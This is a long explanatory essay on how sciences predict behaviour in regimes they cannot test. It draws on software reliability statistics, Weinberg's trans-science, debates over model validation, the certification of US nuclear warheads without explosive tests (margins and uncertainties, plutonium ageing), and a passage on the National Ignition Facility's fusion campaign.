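# Sciences that must predict behaviour in regimes they cannot test

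## Why some behaviour has to be predicted without being tested

Researchers in several sciences have to predict how a system will behave in an untested regime, a range of conditions in which nobody has observed the system and nobody can try it out first. Weapons designers, climate scientists, earthquake engineers and epidemiologists do this for at least part of their work, and developers of AI systems face a similar problem. They build a model from what they can observe, check it where they can, and then rely on it beyond the range they have checked.

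NASA faced a mild version of the problem in April 2026. The heat shield of its Orion capsule had come back from the uncrewed Artemis I flight of 2022 with damage in 103 places, and the next flight, Artemis II, carried four astronauts. Hours before they re-entered the atmosphere, NASA believed it had found a fix that would prevent a repeat (Wicho, 2026, *La reentrada en la atmósfera, prueba final para Artemisa II*), but no Orion had yet returned from the Moon with that fix. The prediction held. NASA (2026) announced in October that the shield had performed as expected, and Lausson (2026), in *À 2 200 °C au retour, le bouclier d'Orion séparait les astronautes*, reported nine damaged areas. NASA could in principle have flown another mission to test the fix without a crew first, but many fields don't have that option.

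### What stands in the way of a test

The obstacles differ in kind:

- A law, treaty or policy may forbid the test, which is why weapons laboratories certify nuclear warheads without exploding them.
- There may be only one copy of the system. Climate scientists have one Earth and no spare to keep as a control.
- The event may be too rare. A town has to choose the height of its flood wall long before the thousand-year flood arrives.
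- The process may be too slow. Nuclear waste stays dangerous for far longer than any experiment can run.
- The test may itself be the harm. Releasing a new virus to see how far it spreads would start the epidemic that the experiment was meant to help prevent.

These reasons overlap (a reactor meltdown is both rare and harmful), but it helps to know which one prevents testing, because that determines what evidence is left. Researchers can still test the parts of a system when full-scale tests are banned. If the event is rare, planners can pool records from other places.

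### The basic terms, and a bowling ball

The National Research Council's *Assessing the Reliability of Complex Models* (2012), a study from the US National Academies, explains most of the vocabulary with a bowling ball. An experimenter wants to know how long the ball takes to fall 100 metres, but the only tower is 60 metres high. The model includes only gravity, so the fall time is t = √(2h/g), where h is the height and g is the acceleration due to gravity. The example assumes the experimenter knows only that g is between 8 and 12 metres per second squared, so the predicted time for the 100-metre fall is between 4.1 and 5.0 seconds.

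Verification means checking that a computer code solves its equations correctly. Here, the experimenter compares the program's fall times with the exact formula, which requires no drops. Calibration means adjusting a model's parameters until its output matches known data. The experimenter drops the ball from 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 metres and keeps the values of g that fit. A prediction for 35 metres is then interpolation, because it lies within the range of the data, while predictions for 60 and 100 metres are extrapolation. The experimenter can still do the 60-metre drop, which is an out-of-sample test because it wasn't used to fit g. The measured time agrees well with the prediction.

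Validation is the wider and usually harder job of checking that the equations describe the real system well enough for a stated purpose. In *The Reliability of Computer Predictions*, Babuška and Oden (2006) argue that engineers can verify codes with high confidence, and that validation is the bottleneck. In the bowling ball example, success at 60 metres is encouraging for a prediction at 100 metres, but the National Research Council knows of no formal way to measure how encouraging. The model leaves out air resistance, which hardly matters for a bowling ball at these speeds. It would matter for a basketball, and more so the longer the fall, so a gravity-only model could predict short drops well and long ones badly.

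Adding air resistance to the model does not solve the problem. In a later version of the example, the experimenter has dropped a basketball, a baseball and a bowling ball, and wants the 100-metre time for a softball. The softball's size and density fall within the range of the other three, so the prediction seems to be interpolation in everything except height. But its surface is different, and according to the National Research Council, how much extra uncertainty to add for that is an open research question. Real models have far more inputs, and with enough inputs almost every new case lies outside the region that the data enclose, so few predictions count as interpolation.

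The example also involves two kinds of uncertainty. Aleatory uncertainty comes from chance in the system. The ball leaves the hand slightly differently each time, and the resulting spread remains however much the experimenter learns. Epistemic uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge, such as not knowing g or whether air resistance matters, and evidence could reduce it. More drops from 60 metres will determine g more precisely, but they will reveal little about an effect that only becomes important higher up.

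The probability that one weapon fails doesn't show whether weapons would fail independently or together. Suppose each weapon in a stockpile has a 10% chance of being a dud. If the cause is random manufacturing faults, the chance that two given weapons both fail is 1%, and the chance that every weapon in a large stockpile fails is negligible. If the 10% is instead the chance that the science behind the design is wrong, there is a 10% chance that they all fail.

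### What a clean test record can show

Where people can run tests, the simplest evidence is a count of successes and failures. If a system fails with probability p on each of n independent trials, the chance of seeing no failures is (1−p)ⁿ. After n trials without a failure, the 95% upper bound on p is the value that makes this chance 5%. That value is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or very nearly 3/n once n is more than a few dozen. So 300 clean trials show only that the failure rate is below about 1%, and a system that fails 1% of the time will still get through 300 trials without a failure about one time in twenty. For a single success, such as one crewed flight with a new fix, the exact bound is 95%, so the count alone is almost no evidence of reliability.

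The bound also assumes that the trials resemble the intended use. A million trials without a failure under one set of conditions do not bound the failure rate under different conditions.

Some requirements are far stricter than 1%. Civil aviation standards require fewer than one catastrophic failure condition per billion hours of operation. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years, and an aircraft has many critical systems. By the 3/n rule, showing that one system meets the standard takes three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years of running a single copy.

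Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, calculated the expected wait for the first failure under a requirement ten times as strict, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure per ten-hour mission. The wait is about 10 billion hours, which is 1.14 million years on one machine or 114 years on 10,000 machines running side by side.

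They also considered predicting a program's reliability by extending the trend in its failure rate as engineers remove bugs. In one program from an earlier experiment, the failure rate per input fell from 0.98 to below 0.001 over the first six bugs. If that trend continued, the program would meet the requirement after 23 bugs, but finding the 23rd would take about 340,000 years of testing. Across the six programs they examined, the estimates ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years, assuming the trend continues unchanged far beyond the data. The exception is a system that acts rarely and that engineers can test quickly. If it handles one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, the expected testing time drops to 1.3 years.

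Littlewood and Strigini reach the same conclusion with a Bayesian argument, which treats probability as a degree of belief that evidence updates. An observer who starts out knowing nothing and sees t hours without failure should give even odds on another t hours without failure. This observer must therefore watch a billion failure-free hours before giving even odds on a billion more. Anyone who wants to claim more must start with strong beliefs, which need their own justification.

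The obvious grounds for predicting software's reliability without testing it are weak. If we knew nothing about a development method beforehand and it has succeeded ten times out of ten, there is still a one-in-twelve chance that the next product will fall short. Separately written versions of a program tend to fail on the same difficult inputs, so running several in parallel helps less than it would if they failed independently. Proofs apply to a formal description of the product, which may be wrong. Combining this evidence helps, but not by the several orders of magnitude required. Bridge engineers have better grounds for prediction, because a beam that survives twice the expected load will very probably survive the expected load. Software has no general equivalent of load, and a tiny change of input can produce a completely different output. I think this difference is the main reason physical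 sciences can sometimes extrapolate where software engineers cannot.

Natural-hazard engineers express rare rates as return periods. The return period T of a given level of flooding or ground shaking is the inverse of the probability that it is exceeded in any one year. If that probability stays the same from year to year, the chance of at least one exceedance in n years is 1−(1−1/T)ⁿ, the same expression that Butler and Finelli use for software failures. A building designed for the 475-year level of shaking therefore has about a 10% chance of experiencing stronger shaking within 50 years. Over 475 years the chance is 63%, so a return period does not guarantee that many years without an exceedance.

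### Weinberg's trans-science

In *Science and Trans-Science* (1972), the American nuclear physicist Alvin Weinberg used the term "trans-scientific" for questions that "can be asked of science and yet which cannot be answered by science". His best-known example is the genetic effect of low-dose radiation. High-dose experiments had shown that 30 roentgens of X-rays double the spontaneous mutation rate in mice. If the effect is proportional to the dose, then 150 millirem (slightly less than the yearly exposure that standard-setting bodies accepted at the time) raises the rate by 0.5%. Detecting that increase directly would take about 8 billion mice at 95% confidence, or 195 million at 60% confidence.

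The number is so large because the extra mutations have to be distinguished from the ordinary ones, and the sample needed is proportional to the inverse square of the effect. Weinberg considered raising the dose about 30-fold, which would reduce the experiment to some 10 million mice. The alternative is to extrapolate from high doses, but the result then depends on the shape of the dose-response curve. He noted indirect evidence that the response at low doses is quadratic. A purely quadratic curve through the same 30-roentgen point would make the effect at 150 millirem 200 times smaller than the straight line does.

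Reactor accidents were another of his cases. Analysts estimated the chance of a catastrophe at around one in ten million per reactor per year by multiplying the failure rates of components along each path to an accident. Nobody could prove that they had thought of every path, and a direct check would mean running something like 1,000 reactors for 10,000 years. Large dams raise the same difficulty. They are too big for a full-scale prototype, and since a dam may serve for a century, nobody would wait for a prototype to show its weaknesses. Engineers respond by overbuilding. This adds margin, the term used here for the distance between the expected operating point and the threshold at which the system fails.

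Weinberg thought that scientists should first answer whatever they could, and that adversary hearings, with cross-examination of experts, were the best way to handle the rest. He also counted predictions of individual human behaviour and judgements of scientific value as trans-scientific, which stretches the term a good deal. A letter in *Minerva*, also titled *Science and Trans-Science*, objected that he had mixed questions science can never answer with those it cannot answer yet. The objection seems right, and it matters in practice because a better account of how radiation damages cells could narrow the answer without an experiment on 8 billion mice, which nobody will fund.

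### Whether anyone can validate a model of nature

Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz (1994) raised a broader doubt in *Verification, Validation, and Confirmation of Numerical Models in the Earth Sciences*. They argued that nobody can verify a model of a natural system in the ordinary sense of establishing that it is true, which is a much stronger claim than that its code has been checked. Proof is possible only in a closed system, such as a piece of mathematics, where everything relevant is inside the system and known. Natural systems are open. For instance, a groundwater model needs values for how easily water moves through rock, but hydrologists measure these on a much smaller scale than the model's blocks of rock.

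A model that matches the data may still be wrong, because different models can produce the same output and two errors in one model can cancel each other. Concluding that a model is true because its prediction was correct is the fallacy of affirming the consequent. For example, if rain would keep someone at home, finding them at home does not show that it is raining. Successful predictions therefore confirm a model only partially, though more numerous and varied successes make the model more likely to be sound.

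Oreskes and colleagues acknowledge that this logic applies to every scientific hypothesis, so it cannot by itself distinguish a good model from a bad one. Their practical evidence is stronger. Hydrologists often calibrate a model on part of the data and test it on the rest, but when the model does badly they usually adjust it again, which makes the test part of the calibration. Oreskes and colleagues also cite a review of five groundwater models whose predictions were later compared with what happened. None had predicted accurately, either because the modellers had misconceived the system or because conditions had changed in ways they had not foreseen. Five cases are too few to give a failure rate, but in these cases a good fit to past data did not ensure accurate predictions.

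The philosopher Wendy Parker (2020) replies in *Model Evaluation* that modellers should test whether a model is adequate for a particular purpose, not whether it is true. They already know that their models contain simplifications and fictions, so even talk of "confirming the model" can mislead, because it invites people to trust results that the test didn't cover. She distinguishes success on one occasion from reliability in a type of use, which depends on the user, the method and the circumstances as well as on the model. In her example, forecasters at the US National Hurricane Center might use a storm-surge model to predict whether the sea will exceed hazardous levels within 48 hours. The model could be reliable for them in a climate like today's, but unreliable for someone asking a different question or working in a different climate.

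The National Research Council similarly finds that it is unjustified to call a model simply "validated", and that a proper statement specifies the quantity predicted, the accuracy, and the conditions over which the claim holds.

Judging a model by its adequacy for purpose leaves open who sets the purpose. Oreskes and colleagues earlier criticised analysts who called a nuclear waste model adequate if it served to show compliance with federal regulations, since the regulations might be inadequate. Wallis (2026), in *A challenge for adequacy-for-purpose views of data modeling*, raises a related difficulty for models of data: adequacy for purpose can stop being a good standard of evaluation when the people who produce the data are separate from those who use them.

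Scientists can score next-day temperature forecasts because there are so many of them. In records from Norman, Oklahoma, 90% of actual highs fell within 6°F of the National Weather Service forecast, while 90% fell within 14°F of the prediction from the crude rule that tomorrow will be like today. A model for an untested regime has no such record in the conditions that matter, so its predictions there are extrapolations. Scientists have to judge whether it is adequate there from tests of its parts, its performance in nearby conditions, and reasons to think that the same processes will still control the behaviour.

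## Certifying nuclear warheads without exploding them

The United States conducted the last of its 1,030 nuclear tests in 1992 and has kept to a voluntary moratorium since. Its weapons laboratories must still tell the government every year whether the warheads in storage would work. Only policy prevents them from exploding a warhead to find out. Weapons designers have an advantage over most people who predict behaviour in untested regimes, because they have records of similar tests conducted over 47 years.

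### What the tests had provided

*Nuclear Weapons* (2006), a review by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, reports that before the moratorium, confidence in a warhead rested heavily on the judgement of designers with long experience of successful tests. New designers also learned the work through testing. Testing components one at a time is no substitute for a full nuclear test. The nuclear explosive package, where fission and fusion take place, works in two stages, and energy from the first (the primary) drives the second. The process is very fast and involves extreme temperatures and pressures, and parts of it occur only in a nuclear explosion.

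The test archive is less informative than a thousand tests might suggest. Most tests recorded broad results such as the yield, the total energy released, and few isolated what happened in a particular part of the device. According to GAO, the United States still had no complete set of equations that described the explosion from first principles. Designers filled the gaps in their computer codes with ad hoc multipliers calibrated against test results. Goodwin and Juzaitis, who led weapons work at the Lawrence Livermore and Los Alamos laboratories, acknowledge in *National Certification Methodology for the Nuclear Weapons Stockpile* (2006) that these codes worked best for limited interpolation between tests. While testing continued, the next test could expose a bad extrapolation.

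JASON, an independent group of scientists who advise the US government, tried to estimate how often nuclear tests had surprised the people who planned them. Eardley, Abarbanel and colleagues (2005), in *Quantifications of Margins and Uncertainties (QMU)*, put the number at about 24 out of nearly 1,200, or 2%. (The rate is also about 2% with a total of 1,030.) They based the 24 on informal conversations and suggested that a historian from outside the weapons programme do a proper count.

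I find this crude 2% figure useful because it doesn't depend on anyone's model. Eardley and colleagues compare it with estimates for the Space Shuttle. NASA once put the chance of a fatal crash at one in 100,000, but the real rate was between 1% and 2%. An estimate from the general record of space launches might have given 10%, which is too high but off by a far smaller factor. Eardley and colleagues think 2% probably overstates the risk of expert error for today's warheads, which designers tested and analysed more carefully than earlier ones. It could also understate the risk, since the designers who were wrong 2% of the time had fresh test results to learn from.

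Meanwhile the warheads have changed. Their designers generally planned for them to last about 20 years. Workers built each one largely by hand, and some of the production lines no longer exist, so the laboratories may not be able to reproduce exactly the warheads their predecessors tested.

### How the yearly assessment works

Congress and the president set up the Stockpile Stewardship Program in 1993 to maintain the weapons without explosive tests. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), part of the Department of Energy, now runs it. As the National Academies' *Overview* of 2009 explains, the directors of three laboratories each write to the energy secretary every year with their own judgement on whether the stockpile is safe, reliable and effective, and whether the country needs to resume testing. Los Alamos and Livermore are responsible for the explosive packages, and Sandia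 for the parts that arm and fire them.

The directors draw on several kinds of evidence:

- Surveillance. Staff examine stored weapons for signs of ageing and for manufacturing faults that earlier inspections missed.
- Experiments that produce no nuclear yield. In a subcritical experiment, scientists subject plutonium to explosive shocks but never start a self-sustaining chain reaction. Other facilities, including the giant laser at the National Ignition Facility, approach some of the conditions inside a weapon without equalling them.
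- The archive of past nuclear tests.
- Simulation, which connects all of the above to a prediction for the whole weapon.
- Expert judgement, including reviews by people at the other design laboratory, who have their own codes and methods.

None of the new experiments tests the whole explosive package, so the claim that it would work depends on the simulations and on experts' judgment of how far to trust them.

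### Gates and cliffs

In 2001 Livermore and Los Alamos began developing a common method for weighing this evidence, called quantification of margins and uncertainties. Experts draw up a watch list of things that could make the weapon fail. For each item, they estimate how far the expected operating point is from failure and how wrong that estimate could be.

Eardley and colleagues explain the idea with a car engine. A spark of energy x ignites the fuel in a cylinder, which releases energy R. The engineer chooses a minimum acceptable output R_min, and the threshold x_th is the spark energy that just produces it. A weaker spark fails to ignite the fuel, while the energy released by a stronger one hardly depends on the spark's strength. Ignition is a "gate" because it matters only whether the system passes through it. The steep part of the curve of R against x, around the threshold, is a "cliff".

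Engineers usually estimate the effect of an input error by multiplying it by the slope of the curve, so that δR = (dR/dx)·δx. For several independent inputs, they square the contributions, add them and take the square root. This works when the curve is nearly straight over the range of the error. On the flat part above the cliff, the slope is almost zero, so the formula predicts almost no loss of output from any error in the spark, even one large enough to stop the engine. Near the cliff, the slope is very large and changes quickly, and the output may also depend on the temperature, the fuel mixture or chance. Adding higher-order terms doesn't help, because the series converges slowly or not at all.

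The alternative is to measure distance along the input. Let x₀ be the design value of the spark energy and U the uncertainty. Eardley and colleagues define the margin as

M = x₀ − U − x_th

and the engine needs M to be greater than zero. Others leave U out and define the margin as x₀ − x_th, in which case M has to be greater than U. The choice changes the ratio M/U by exactly one. The National Academies use the second definition for a simple electrical example and get a ratio of 3.3, which would be 2.3 under the first.

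### How large the ratio should be

Suppose an engine has a spark of 50 millijoules and its fuel needs 20 to ignite. The spark might be 7 millijoules weaker than its design value, and the threshold might be 3 millijoules higher than the engineers think. If the engineers add these two figures, the uncertainty U is 10 millijoules. The margin M is 50 − 10 − 20 = 20 millijoules, so M/U is 2.

Whether 2 is enough depends on what U means. If the combined error can never exceed 10 millijoules, the engine always fires and any positive margin is enough. If U is one standard deviation of a normal distribution, the engine misfires when the error is more than three standard deviations in the wrong direction, which happens about once in 740 tries. Eardley and colleagues consider that reliability better than a weapon requires, though probably not good enough for a car.

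Suppose instead that the errors follow a Lorentzian distribution, a bell-shaped curve with much longer tails than the normal distribution, and that 68% of them still fall within 10 millijoules. Someone who had measured a few dozen sparks might not notice the difference, but the misfire rate is now 5.7%, more than 40 times higher. Reducing it to one in 740 again would take a ratio of about 127 and a spark of roughly 1,300 millijoules.

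In practice nobody would build that engine. Eardley and colleagues point out that a long tail usually means a chance that something is broken, and that the better remedy is to find out what. If one engine in 200 has a dead spark plug, no margin calculated for working plugs will bring the failure rate below 0.5%. Aircraft makers have handled such tails with conservative engineering, redundancy and long experience. Weapons designers have too little data on the nuclear components to measure the distribution of errors, so they estimate it from simulations and judgement, and the resulting ratio can look more objective than the judgement behind it.

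When JASON reviewed several real weapons, M/U was between 2 and 10 for most of the failure modes the laboratories had identified. The laboratories had also found a component with an unsatisfactory ratio, and had raised it with a design change that made another part of the system slightly worse. This seems like a good use of the method, because it directs attention to the weakest known point even if the absolute numbers are doubtful.

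### What outside reviewers found

Eardley and colleagues called the method highly promising but unfinished, and GAO broadly agreed a year later. GAO found that the laboratories were already applying the method to two warheads undergoing refurbishment, and that Livermore's calculations had increased its confidence in one of them. But the founding paper required margins to exceed uncertainties "significantly" and did not define the word. Livermore calculated a single ratio for a key failure mode. Los Alamos preferred not to, partly because Defense Department officials might think the method was more formal than it was. The two laboratories also combined uncertainties differently, and Livermore staff conceded that their way of doing so had limited scientific support.

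NNSA replied that the laboratories were already using the method effectively, and that two independent approaches are better than one. I think that's right about the physics but less convincing about the definition of U. The National Academies found in 2009 that the laboratories still had not agreed whether U meant one standard deviation or two. In the invented engine, if the 10 millijoules were two standard deviations rather than one, the misfire rate would be one in a billion instead of one in 740.

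It is also unclear how to combine the results for separate gates into an assessment of the whole weapon. An NNSA advisory council had seen no evidence of a method, even in principle, for calculating the overall probability that an explosive package would work. Livermore and Los Alamos answered that they don't attempt this calculation and check only that each margin is larger than its uncertainty. If a system has ten gates, each with an independent failure chance of one in 740, it fails about 1.3% of the time. But the gates may not be independent, since a system that barely passes one may reach the next in poor condition. Eardley and colleagues noted that following the system from end to end would account for this dependence, but would mean giving up the simple idea of a gate.

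*Use of the QMU Methodology*, another chapter of the National Academies' 2009 study, gives the fullest technical critique. It calls the method "sound and valuable" but the work on uncertainty incomplete. The laboratories had mostly varied a code's inputs and recorded how the output changed. This shows how sensitive the code is to its inputs, but it is informative about the weapon only if the code, though imperfect, gets those sensitivities right. The laboratories did not estimate the errors that come from dividing space and time into finite steps, or from crude treatment of processes too small for the code to resolve. Analysts could then mistake a numerical error for an error in the physics, or the reverse.

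Even if the equations were solved perfectly, there would still be model error, the difference between the equations and nature. The National Academies conclude that this error can be measured only by comparing predictions with experiments, and that there is no clear way to use those measurements to estimate the error for an experiment that hasn't been done, such as the 100-metre drop of the bowling ball.

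In the 2000s NNSA proposed a new design, the "reliable replacement warhead", which it hoped to certify without a nuclear test. According to the National Academies' *QMU and the RRW Program*, this could be possible in principle if the design stayed close to ones that had worked, with ratios of margin to uncertainty above about 3. Ideally it would lie between two tested designs, so that its performance could be predicted by interpolation. But the laboratories had no accepted measure of closeness. A small change towards a point where performance drops sharply may matter more than a large change away from it, and a change that increases one margin can reduce another. Congress denied the project funding for fiscal 2008.

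### Predicting how plutonium ages

The laboratories have had to make their longest-range predictions about plutonium. The core of a primary, called a pit, contains plutonium, and its radioactive decay displaces atoms in the metal and leaves behind other elements, including helium, which forms bubbles. The metal repairs some of this damage by itself.

*Pit Lifetime* (Hemley, Meiron and colleagues, 2007) reports JASON's 2006 review of the laboratories' predictions of how long plutonium pits would last. Scientists know plutonium's decay rates very accurately, so they can calculate with confidence how a pit's composition changes. If that were the only effect of ageing, pits could last from several hundred to over a thousand years. Scientists know less about mechanical strength. Slow tests under ordinary conditions showed that plutonium gets stronger with age, but it was unclear how it would behave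 under the much faster and more violent conditions in a weapon.

The laboratories studied how pits age using old nuclear tests of pits of various ages, laboratory measurements, and simulations in which the properties of plutonium changed over time. They also made plutonium samples that age quickly by adding an isotope that decays faster. Hemley and colleagues wanted samples with the equivalent of a century or more of decay, so that predictions about old pits would become interpolation. This assumes that fast ageing has the same effects as slow ageing, which may not be true because the metal has less time to repair itself between decays. The laboratories kept samples at different temperatures to try to compensate.

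In these studies, a pit's "lifetime" ends when the margin (M, defined to exclude U) has shrunk to the size of the uncertainty (U). The weapon may still work after that point. Even if the plutonium doesn't change, better measurements could lengthen the lifetime, and a newly discovered source of error could shorten it.

When the margin is small, the estimated lifetime is also sensitive to how analysts combine errors. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a margin starts at 12 units with an uncertainty of 10, and ageing removes 0.1 units a year, give or take 0.05. Adding the uncertainties gives a lifetime of 13 years, while treating them as independent errors and taking the square root of the sum of their squares gives almost 20. Hemley and colleagues warned about this kind of disagreement for weapons with low margins.

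The laboratories estimated that most pits would last at least 85 years, according to the official announcement quoted by Arms Control Wonk (2006). JASON estimated a minimum lifetime of more than 100 years for most types of primary, and reported that the laboratories had ways to deal with the rest.

JASON was more cautious in a letter of November 2019, which NNSA (2020) forwarded to Congress. Experiments had by then found changes in aged plutonium. Current assessments showed no impending problem, but the codes the laboratories used might not be valid for aged pits. JASON thought the laboratories had given ageing research too little priority over the previous decade. It recommended restarting pit production as soon as possible, since the stockpile would include some eighty-year-old pits even if everything went well. In the meantime, a variety of weapon types would protect against a fault common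 to all pits of one kind.

NNSA responded with a ten-year research plan, which GAO's *Nuclear Weapons* (2024) estimates will cost about $1 billion. JASON's *Plutonium Aging* (2026), a March review at the plan's halfway point, found that plutonium in the stockpile appears to be ageing slowly, and that the changes so far don't call present performance into question. JASON expects updated margins and uncertainties for each weapon system by fiscal 2030. It is wary of statistical analyses of old data collected for other purposes, and wants outside reviewers to check them rigorously.

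In the 20 years since the 2006 prediction, nobody has reported an ageing problem that threatens performance. This is weak support for the prediction, because 20 years is a small part of a century and the evidence comes from material properties and simulations, not from testing a complete aged weapon. The public summary of 2026 doesn't repeat the figure of 100 years or offer a new one.

The remaining uncertainty about pit ageing is expensive. Liang (2026) reports in *Scientists Find Plutonium Pits Are 'Aging Slowly'* that NNSA is building capacity to make 80 pits a year, and that its working estimate for one of the two factories is $25 billion. Liang suggests the new findings may weaken the case for giving production such priority. JASON still supports restoring production, as insurance against ageing problems that might appear later.

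### Whether the codes need a record of correct predictions

In 2019 John Hopkins and David Sharp, senior scientists at Los Alamos, challenged the basis of stewardship in *The Scientific Foundation for Assessing the Nuclear Performance of Weapons*, an essay in Issues in Science and Technology. They accept that the programme has greatly improved the science, but argue that the only unequivocal way to validate a simulation is a record of correct predictions, which nobody can build for today's weapons without nuclear tests. Laboratories check their codes against the archive, but almost all the devices in it were new when they exploded. A small change in an old weapon may have a large effect, especially in a design tightly optimised for size and weight. Hopkins and Sharp think that the standard has slipped as a result, from direct evidence that a weapon works to a lack of evidence that it doesn't.

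They seem to be right on the central point, and the National Academies' view of model error supports them. The archive of past tests can't fill the gap. NNSA planned a demanding exercise in which the laboratories would try to reproduce a representative group of past tests with one consistent set of models, instead of adjusting the model for each test. But the modellers already know those results, so this is not a clean out-of-sample test. The archive also lacks tests of sufficiently old pits. Any pit exploded by 1992 was at most 47 years old, well short of the eighty-year-old pits that JASON expects.

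It's less clear that a few new tests would provide the record Hopkins and Sharp want. If NNSA exploded three warheads of one type and all three worked, the count alone would establish with 95% confidence only that the failure rate was below 63%. Lowering that bound to 5% would take 59 successes for each type of weapon. Eardley and colleagues had already concluded that even renewed testing could not make the archive large enough for confident statistics. But if scientists correctly predicted the yield and a series of other measurements in advance, that would be much stronger evidence for the code than a weapon merely going off. The argument for testing depends on these detailed comparisons.

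Designers also relied on extrapolation before 1992. Hopkins and Sharp say that designers always had to extend their assessments from a limited set of tested conditions to all the conditions in which the military might use a weapon. Designers now have to extrapolate further from the data, and they cannot use a later test to correct a mistake.

They are also not reassured that stewardship had found no problem that only a nuclear test could resolve. In the past, some serious faults were found only because of a test, so a programme without tests might miss such faults. I think the clean record is still some evidence, because inspections and non-nuclear experiments can reveal many kinds of fault, but it is weak evidence about faults that appear only in a nuclear explosion. Goodwin and Juzaitis recommend that "red teams" look for failure modes that the watch list has missed. These separate groups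 would have the power to do their own analysis and question everything the designers have done.

*Nuclear Stockpile Reliability*, in Issues in Science and Technology, contains two replies. John Browne, a former director of Los Alamos, agrees that testing would increase technical confidence, but thinks it could lead other countries to test, including some that have never had nuclear weapons. He notes that the government has certified the stockpile every year since 1997, and proposes that an independent group assess in depth how much confidence stewardship justifies. Robert Monroe, a retired vice admiral and former director of the Defense Nuclear Agency, wants underground tests to resume immediately. He writes that the codes "have never been verified", a stronger claim than Hopkins and Sharp make. The laboratories have compared the codes with past tests and with many non-nuclear experiments,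 but those comparisons don't establish how accurate the codes are for complete weapons in their present state.

Browne's proposal looks like the most useful of these. The disagreement about testing is partly about foreign policy, which work on codes will not settle. But a group with access to the classified evidence could ask the laboratories to predict the results of new subcritical experiments before running them, and publish how often they were right. That would provide a track record, though only for part of the system.

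### The testing order of 2025

At the end of October 2025, President Trump announced on social media that he had ordered the Pentagon to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. Nothing in the technical assessment had suggested that he would. The Foreign Service Journal (2026) points out that the stockpile had been certified only weeks earlier, and that any radical change since then would have surprised the laboratory directors. The Arms Control Association's *No Need to Test, Says NNSA Nominee* reported that Brandon Williams, Trump's choice to run NNSA, had told senators in April that he would not recommend explosive testing.

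It was unclear what the president had ordered. In *Statement from NTI CEO Ernest J. Moniz*, Moniz, a former energy secretary, thought the wording might refer to missiles and other delivery systems, which Russia had recently tested. Within days, Chris Wright, the energy secretary at the time, said he expected tests of the other parts of a weapon, with no nuclear explosion, according to ExchangeMonitor's *Trump* (2025).

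The dispute is partly about what counts as a test. The United States interprets its moratorium as a ban on any explosion with a self-sustaining chain reaction, however small. It has accused Russia and China of very low-yield tests that break this standard, and a State Department official repeated the charge against China in February 2026. The Arms Control Association says that no other country is conducting nuclear explosive tests and that the United States has no technical, military or political reason to resume them.

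The administration has kept open the option of explosive testing. In March 2026, Thomas DiNanno, the under secretary of state for arms control, told senators that officials had not decided what a testing programme would look like, and he did not rule out full-scale underground explosions (Republic World, 2026). In May, Wright said the country did not need explosive testing, though he and Williams, by then head of NNSA, acknowledged that the president could still choose it (ExchangeMonitor, *Wright*, 2026).

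More recent steps have concerned monitoring. On 30 September, the NNSA set off a chemical explosion underground in Nevada to improve its ability to detect low-yield nuclear tests (NNSA, 2026). A week later, Atwood and Winkie (2026) reported that the US administration was pressing China to agree to reciprocal visits to nuclear sites.

The two most likely kinds of test would help little with the problem that Hopkins and Sharp describe. A very low-yield test would leave out most of the process that the codes have to predict. A full-scale test could cover that process, but the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Nuclear Weapons Tests* describes a policy of being ready within 36 months to explode a weapon from the stockpile with only "limited diagnostics". Such a test could show whether that weapon worked, but scientists would need many more measurements to find out whether the codes had predicted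 the result for the right reasons.

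## Fusion ignition as a check on the weapons laboratories' simulations

Scientists at the National Ignition Facility (NIF), Livermore's giant laser, have twice predicted the outcome of a fusion experiment in conditions that no laboratory had reached, and then run the experiment. They expected a fuel capsule to ignite by 2012, but none did. In late 2022 they gave a new design roughly even odds of igniting, and it did. Weapons scientists can rarely check a prediction about an untested regime so directly.

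### What the laser does to a capsule

NIF fires 192 laser beams into a hohlraum, a metal cylinder about the size of a pencil eraser. The beams heat its inner walls, which give off X-rays that strike a capsule roughly a millimetre across. The capsule's outer shell, called the ablator, heats up and flies outward, and the recoil drives the rest inward. A frozen layer of deuterium and tritium, two heavy forms of hydrogen, lines the inside of the shell. A good implosion creates a hot spot at the centre and squeezes the fuel around it to about 50 times the density of gold.

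Deuterium and tritium fuse to produce a neutron and an alpha particle (a helium nucleus). Most neutrons escape, but the alpha particles heat the nearby fuel. If they heat it faster than it loses energy, more fuel fuses and the burn spreads until the capsule flies apart. Because of this feedback, a small change in the implosion can greatly change the yield.

Under a 1997 National Academy of Sciences definition, a capsule ignites when it releases more fusion energy than the laser delivered to the target. The ratio of the two energies is the target gain, so ignition means a gain above 1. Ignition in this sense is still far from a working power plant. In the successful 2022 shot, the laser delivered about 2 megajoules (MJ) to the target but drew about 300 MJ from the grid, according to FedScoop's *Machine-learning models predicted ignition in fusion breakthrough experiment*.

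### The campaign that was expected to ignite

The National Ignition Campaign aimed to demonstrate ignition, if possible, by the end of September 2012. Its scientists acknowledged that they did not fully understand all the physics. Installing and checking equipment also took up about half of the three years, according to *Review of the National Ignition Campaign 2009-2012*, which left them less time to work towards ignition.

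Livermore's earlier laser, Nova, delivered 120 kilojoules, according to a timeline in *Machine Learning Enabled Quantitative Prediction of the First-Ever Igniting Inertial Confinement Fusion* (Kustowski, Gaffney and colleagues, 2023). The ignition shots used 1,200 to 1,600 kilojoules, so scientists were relying on codes from the era of smaller lasers at at least ten times the energy.

Physics Today's *NIF may never ignite, DOE admits* (2016) recalls that NIF's supporters gave "virtual assurances" of ignition in 2009. Stephen Bodner, a former head of laser fusion at the Naval Research Laboratory, had disagreed since 1995. He expected instabilities and unpredictable magnetic fields in the hot plasma to spoil the symmetry of the implosion.

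The capsules did not ignite. *External Review of the National Ignition Campaign* (Crandall, 2012) summarised the opinions of outside experts who met that May. State-of-the-art codes had predicted that the designs would ignite, or at least show substantial heating by alpha particles. The campaign measured its progress by combining yield with fuel compression, on a scale where a capsule releasing 1 MJ scores 1. It had reached 0.1. None of the reviewers thought ignition was likely by the end of the year. Several were optimistic about the next few years, but ignition took ten years.

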